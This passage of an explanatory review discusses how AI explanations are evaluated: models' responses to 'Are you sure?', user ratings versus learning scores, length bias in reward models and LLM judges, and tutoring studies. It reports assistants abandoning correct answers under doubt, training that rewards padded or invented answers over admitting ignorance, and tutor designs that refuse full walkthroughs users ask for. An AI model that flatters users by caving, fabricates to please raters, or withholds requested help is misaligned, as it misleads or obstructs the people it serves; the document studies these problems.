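The models also reacted to doubt very differently. GPT-4o kept more than 99% of its correct answers to solvable problems, but it also kept over 70% of its wrong ones. A DeepSeek model corrected between 62% and 70% of its wrong answers, but abandoned between 31% and 43% of its correct ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 98% of its correct answers to solvable problems, but gave 36 as its answer to 1,127 of the impossible ones.

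The figures for wrong answers to solvable problems are less certain for GPT-4o and Claude, which made so few mistakes that each model's percentages are based on fewer than a hundred answers. All five models now have successors, so the study is better evidence that models can differ in this way than evidence of how current assistants behave.

Either tendency would cause trouble in an explanation. If a student asks, "Shouldn't it be the chance that the null hypothesis is true?", an assistant that gives in confirms the most common misreading of a p-value. An assistant that never gives in leaves the nurse with the wrong result even after she points out that it swapped the two healing rates. In both cases, the assistant should check the claim again and explain why it changed or kept its answer.

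The scripts cover only doubts about whether an answer is correct. After an explanation, "Are you sure?" may also mean that the user didn't follow it or that it contradicts something they learned elsewhere. A student who asks this after a correct definition of the p-value may need to hear why the usual misreading is wrong, and an assistant that just replies "Yes" won't find that out.

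## Satisfaction ratings and learning scores

A scripted user can ask "Are you sure?" but has no opinion of the answer, so developers who want opinions ask people to rate answers, which is quick and cheap. People are good at judging whether an answer was tedious, for example, but worse at judging whether it taught them anything, since a student who has misread a definition may be happy with it. A few researchers have therefore compared ratings with test scores.

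### What people complain about

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Users' Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses*, asked 107 people to pick out disappointing replies from their own recent chats. Participants assigned each reply to one or more of seven types of complaint and rated their dissatisfaction from 1 to 10. The final analysis covers only GPT-3.5, an old model, but it is still useful for identifying the kinds of complaint people make. The table shows the four most common, with separate figures for people who said they knew little or a lot about how language models work.

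| Complaint | Share of complaints | Average severity | Share, low knowledge | Share, high knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood what the user wanted | 32% | 5.6 | 30% | 32% |
| Too general, unoriginal or short of information | 21% | 5.1 | 27% | 18% |
| Disappointing format, including length and tone | 20% | 6.1 | 15% | 25% |
| Wrong or inconsistent information | 16% | 6.5 | 12% | 17% |

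Complaints that an answer said too little fall in the second row, and complaints that it said too much in the third. The participants rated their knowledge of language models, which our statistician may know very little about, so the table doesn't show that beginners in a subject want more detail and experts want less. The third row also includes complaints about tone and structure, so it can't show how many people found the answers too long.

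The most common complaint often came with the others, and it may explain some of them. If the nurse asks about a p-value and gets four paragraphs on test statistics, she may call the answer too long, though she might have read four paragraphs about wound healing without complaint.

People also rated how well their attempts to fix a bad answer had worked. Requests for a different format, such as "make it shorter", averaged 6.45 out of 10. Asking for "more" or "another" averaged 3.06, although people tried this only 18 times. In about a third of cases, they didn't try to fix the answer. A user can easily say that an answer is too long, but someone who needs more information may not know what to ask for. This is another reason for an assistant to make its offers specific.

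Users seem to complain about missing detail less often when nobody asks them for complaints. *WildFeedback* (2024) examined dissatisfaction that users expressed during their chats, and only 5.5% of it concerned insufficient detail. Factual problems caused much more of it. The two studies sorted complaints differently, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but a developer who relied on spontaneous complaints would probably hear little about missing detail.

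### Do people like answers that fit them?

The students who tested ExPerT liked answers written for their level, but the benefit varied with how much they knew. In the follow-up with 16 of them, matching the answer to the student's own stated level raised the average rating for novices' questions from 3.60 to 4.08 out of 5. The average rose from 3.52 to 4.28 for experts' questions, though there were only 25 such questions, and barely changed for intermediate questions, from 3.66 to 3.67.

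A plausible reason is that the model already pitched its ordinary answers near the middle. If so, adjusting the level matters most to people far from the middle, like the nurse and the statistician, and an average over all users understates their gains. The evidence for this is thin, though, because Park and colleagues had few students, and answers based on the system's guess did improve the intermediate ratings, to 3.83.

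An answer can have the right depth and still be the wrong length. *LikeBench* (Rahman, Sun and colleagues, 2025) scores the two separately, each from 1 to 5. "Knowledge adaptation" measures whether an explanation suits the user's background, without over-explaining or leaving jargon unexplained. "Conversation length fit" measures whether the user is comfortable with the reply's length.

GPT-5 did best on knowledge adaptation, with 4.40, but scored only 3.49 on length. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 3.93 on knowledge adaptation and 3.95 on length. Rahman and colleagues read GPT-5's replies and found that it often wrote long, comprehensive answers to users who wanted short ones. GPT-5 also had the best overall score, so a single rating would have hidden this problem.

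These scores come from simulated users played by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers compared the results with their own reading for five of the 50 user profiles. Simulated users tend to be too easy to please, and no real person learned from these conversations, so the scores can't show whether well-fitted answers teach more. They do show that developers should ask about depth and length separately. Most of the real users who tried the complexity slider also complained that ordinary chat sometimes gave them too much and sometimes too little.

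Ratings can also favour a false answer over an honest admission of ignorance. Participants in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with made-up ones, and least satisfied when the assistant declined to answer. If the nurse gives only the p-value and asks how much better the new dressing is, the right reply is that a p-value can't show this. An assistant might well get a higher rating by inventing a healing rate.

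### How a taste for longer answers gets into training

Ratings matter more when developers train assistants on them. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people choose between two answers, and developers train a separate *reward model* to predict these choices. Developers then train the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

A common way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, use a version of it to learn which teaching style a user prefers. In its simplest form, if answers A and B have scores a and b, then:

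probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

An invented example shows how this can reward length. A hundred raters compare a short explanation of the p-value with the same explanation plus a paragraph of background. Eighty are new to statistics, and 56 of them (70%) choose the longer version. The other 20 know the subject, and four of them (20%) choose the longer version. The longer version wins 60 times out of 100, so its score is higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41.

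A reward model with no information about who is asking will add that 0.41 for everybody. The assistant learns to include the paragraph even for a statistician, although 16 of the 20 experts voted against it. Rahman and colleagues make the general point that this kind of training tends to satisfy many users moderately and few fully. Lee and colleagues add that it rewards comprehensive answers in one message and gives models little guidance on spreading information over several.

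Developers also use language models as judges because they are cheaper than people, but these judges tend to favour long answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how the same judge ranked different answers to the same medical question, allowing for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared in the list. Answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average in one set of questions, and three places higher in six-turn conversations. Some of the longer answers may have deserved their higher rank, since they had room for more useful information.

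One way to check is to compare the judges' scores with people's. In *DeepRepoQA* (2026), which tested answers about computer code, the judges scored answers of under 100 words an average of 4.85 points lower than people did, but answers of 100 to 300 words only 1.16 points lower. The judges therefore favored longer answers more than people did, but length explained only about 3% of the variation in the gap. This comparison can't detect a preference for length that judges and people share.

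#### Correcting for length

An evaluator can estimate how much of an assistant's success comes from writing more, then subtract that part. AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model chooses between two assistants' answers, gained such a correction in 2024. The correction greatly reduced how much an assistant could gain just by being told to be wordy. Judges without one can still favour longer answers, as the medical results from November 2026 show.

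A correction removes an incentive to pad answers, but it doesn't help the assistant identify who needs the extra text. In the invented example, it would remove the 0.41 and treat the two explanations as equally good. Most of the beginners would still prefer the explanation with the paragraph, and most of the experts would prefer the one without it. The reward model would need information about the person asking to learn this difference.

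### Ratings and learning in the same conversations

The most direct comparison of ratings with learning comes from the 705 conversations that Lee and colleagues collected to check their simulated user. They recruited four groups of about 60 people, two for mathematics and two for professional questions, and used a ten-question test to classify each person as novice, intermediate or advanced. Each person had three conversations.

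In one group for each subject, the three conversations used different instructions to the same model:

- The adaptive assistant judged the user's level afresh at every turn. A novice got one idea in three or four plain sentences, while an advanced user could get two ideas at once.
- The comprehensive assistant covered the question, its background and the questions likely to come next, in up to ten sentences.
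- The Socratic assistant wrote two or three sentences at most and mainly asked the user to reason about the next step.

The other two groups compared GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro. All three had the same simple instructions, such as to adapt to the student and not to give the complete answer in the first reply.

The ratings covered overall quality, how well the explanations fitted the person's level, and whether they got too much information at once. From the mathematics groups' tests, Lee and colleagues measured learning as the share of the possible improvement that a person achieved:

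gain = (score after − score before) / (highest possible score − score before)

Someone whose score rises from 4 to 6 on a ten-question test has earned two of the six points still available, a gain of 0.33.

Among the 123 mathematics participants, those who gave higher quality ratings tended to learn less, though the link was weak. The rank correlation between rated quality and measured gain was −0.27, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly and −1 that they were reversed. One ranking therefore accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the other. Among novices, even higher ratings for fit to their level tended to go with less learning (a correlation of −0.32).

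#### Why the ratings might mislead

This pattern could have several causes. A smooth explanation may make people feel they have understood, so they stop checking. Working through a difficulty can be unpleasant and still teach something. People who already knew more might also have enjoyed the conversation but had little left to learn.

The last possibility is a serious problem for the measure. On a ten-question test, a person who scores 9 before the conversation and 8 after it has a gain of −1, because only one point was left to gain. In an average, that one careless slip cancels out the gains of three people who each gained 0.33. Advanced users in the group that compared models had an average gain of −0.15 and gave the highest average rating for quality, 7.05 out of 10.

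Lee and colleagues reply that the correlation was already negative among novices (−0.21) and intermediate users (−0.36), who had more room to improve. Only the intermediate figure is statistically significant on its own. The novice correlation also combines two groups that had quite different conversations. Novices who tried the three sets of instructions gained 0.12 on average and rated the quality at 4.15, while those who tried the three models gained 0.02 and rated it at 5.83. Merging these groups would push the correlation below zero even if ratings and learning were unrelated within each. Merging can't explain the intermediate result, because the group of intermediate users that gave higher ratings also gained more.

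The gains were small in every group, with the best group averaging 0.17. Small gains are hard to measure with a short test, and nobody randomly assigned people to be satisfied or dissatisfied. The result is a good reason not to substitute ratings for a test, but it doesn't show that making an explanation more pleasant makes it less effective.

Feeling overloaded did not reliably indicate how much users learned either. Advanced users who reported more overload tended to learn less (correlation −0.30), while novices who reported more tended to learn more (0.26), although the novice result could be chance.

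#### What the three strategies did and didn't test

The published averages don't show which strategy taught people most, because they are broken down by the user's level and not by strategy. Lee and colleagues do mention that the top-ranked strategy changed with the level. They have released the conversations, so someone else could compare the strategies.

Even that would not settle the question of offering detail. The adaptive and Socratic assistants were instructed not to give a full walkthrough, even if the user asked for one. If a user asked for a full explanation, the adaptive assistant was supposed to give the next idea and stop. This differs greatly from Moore's designs, which give short answers that users can expand. The comprehensive assistant supplied extra material without being asked, and was supposed to offer a new direction only when it had nothing left to add.

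The refusals may also have affected the ratings. Novices who tried the three strategies rated the fit to their level at only 3.35 out of 10 on average, although one assistant adapted to them at every turn. Some may have given low ratings because the assistant kept refusing to answer their questions.

### Explanations that judges liked

A language model's ratings of an explanation might be a good guide to learning even if learners' own ratings are not, since a model can compare the explanation with the correct method. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* with a lesson on finding a fault in an electrical circuit.

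The best first test is the one that splits the possible faults most evenly. If the smaller part contains a share p of them, the information the test provides, in bits, is:

information = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four gives 1 bit of information, while a test that separates one fault from the other seven gives 0.54 bits. The researchers scored people's choices by how much information each test gave, so a fairly good test earned partial credit.

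A group of language models wrote explanations of the strategy, and three models judged them on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and level of detail. The judges preferred these explanations over ones from simpler prompting. On two other tasks, they also preferred explanations written this way over fill-in templates that had successfully taught people in earlier research. The researchers then chose among the top-scoring explanations by hand because some described the strategy wrongly.

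In the trial, 40 people practised without an explanation, 62 received the AI explanations and 42 received short ones by an expert. Everyone saw feedback on their practice answers. They then chose tests for circuits, for blocked water pipes and for finding a number in an ordered list. The three groups did not differ significantly on any of these tasks. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, but no one could have predicted from the judges' high scores that a benefit would be so hard to find.

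Ai and colleagues then looked at the 56 people who had done well on their first question. In the circuit task, those given the expert's explanation did about one standard deviation better than those given the AI's explanation or none. The expert wrote briefly about the central rule, while the AI explanations were better organised but wordier. This result fits the expertise reversal effect. However, the researchers examined several subgroups after the main comparison found nothing, so the result needs a new trial before anyone relies on it.

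The study didn't collect these learners' ratings of how much they liked the explanations, so it is evidence only against using language models to predict what will teach people. The evidence against using learners' own ratings comes from the KnowSim conversations. Both used particular models, and newer ones may write better explanations, but that wouldn't make ratings a more trustworthy way to find out whether they do.

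### Does a longer answer help?

*Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that after longer replies from an AI tutor, students' next messages tended to show less understanding and more renewed confusion. Replies that developed their point in concrete terms were associated with better understanding, even after adjusting for length. For a student confused about p-values, a worked example with 160 patients in each group might justify a longer reply, while a second abstract definition might not.

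The researchers didn't control how long the replies were, and a tutor may write more when a student is badly stuck, so the student's confusion could have caused the longer replies. They suggest experiments that vary length and concreteness separately, which would be a better test than asking people whether they prefer long answers.

*Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) found that longer conversations with a language model about politics went with greater knowledge gains among people with high political efficacy, the sense that they can understand and influence politics. Among people with low efficacy, conversation length made no significant difference. This is also a correlation, but designs that depend on follow-up questions may mainly help people who are already confident.

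Length also affects whether people notice mistakes. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) gave people AI answers of three lengths, some of them wrong. When the answer was wrong, people were much more likely to reach the right one after reading a medium-length version than after a short or a long one. The researchers suggest that a medium answer gives readers enough reasoning to examine without giving them too much to read. The best length will vary with the question, but the finding suggests that an assistant should show the step a user would need to check. If it tells the nurse that about 12 more patients in every hundred healed, it could add the two healing rates so that she can see whether it has swapped them.

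### Measuring what the user came for

Some people ask for an explanation because they want to learn, and others because they want to get something done. The student with an exam wants to learn, so a developer should test the student later, on a new example and without an assistant. The test could be a multiple-choice question about a trial with p = 0.20, with the usual misreadings among the answers. A test straight after the conversation is easier to run, but the student may only be repeating the assistant's words.

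The nurse belongs to the second group, so the useful measures are whether she makes a sensible decision about the dressing, whether she catches a mistake in the answer, and how long it all takes. She doesn't need to be able to define a p-value next week. If the statistician wants a sentence for lay readers, the developer should ask lay readers what they think it means. A learning score would count both cases as failures, because neither the nurse nor the statistician would have learned much statistics.

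The same behaviour can therefore be right for one user and wrong for another. Refusing to give a full walkthrough may help a student who has asked for practice, but it would obstruct a nurse who has five minutes before her shift. Users don't always say whether they want to be taught or just want the answer, and they may change their minds halfway through, as when the nurse becomes curious about why 0.03 isn't the chance of a fluke. An assistant could take a request such as "just tell me" at face value unless the user has already asked to be taught.

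Satisfaction is still worth measuring in both groups. Only the user can say whether an explanation felt condescending, and a student who gives up in irritation won't learn from the rest. Depth, length and tone should each have a separate question, because a developer can't tell from a single score what to change.

Developers should be most careful about user satisfaction when an assistant automatically adapts to it. Puech and colleagues built a system that shows two answers to each question, in different teaching styles, and learns from which one the user picks. They tested it with simulated students, and even two of the researchers, reading the same description of a student, agreed only about 70% of the time on which answer that student would prefer. With real students, such a system could learn that someone likes a concise cheat sheet and keep supplying it, whether or not it works. For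 students who want to learn, a safer design would also check how they do on the next problem, and change the style if they keep making mistakes.
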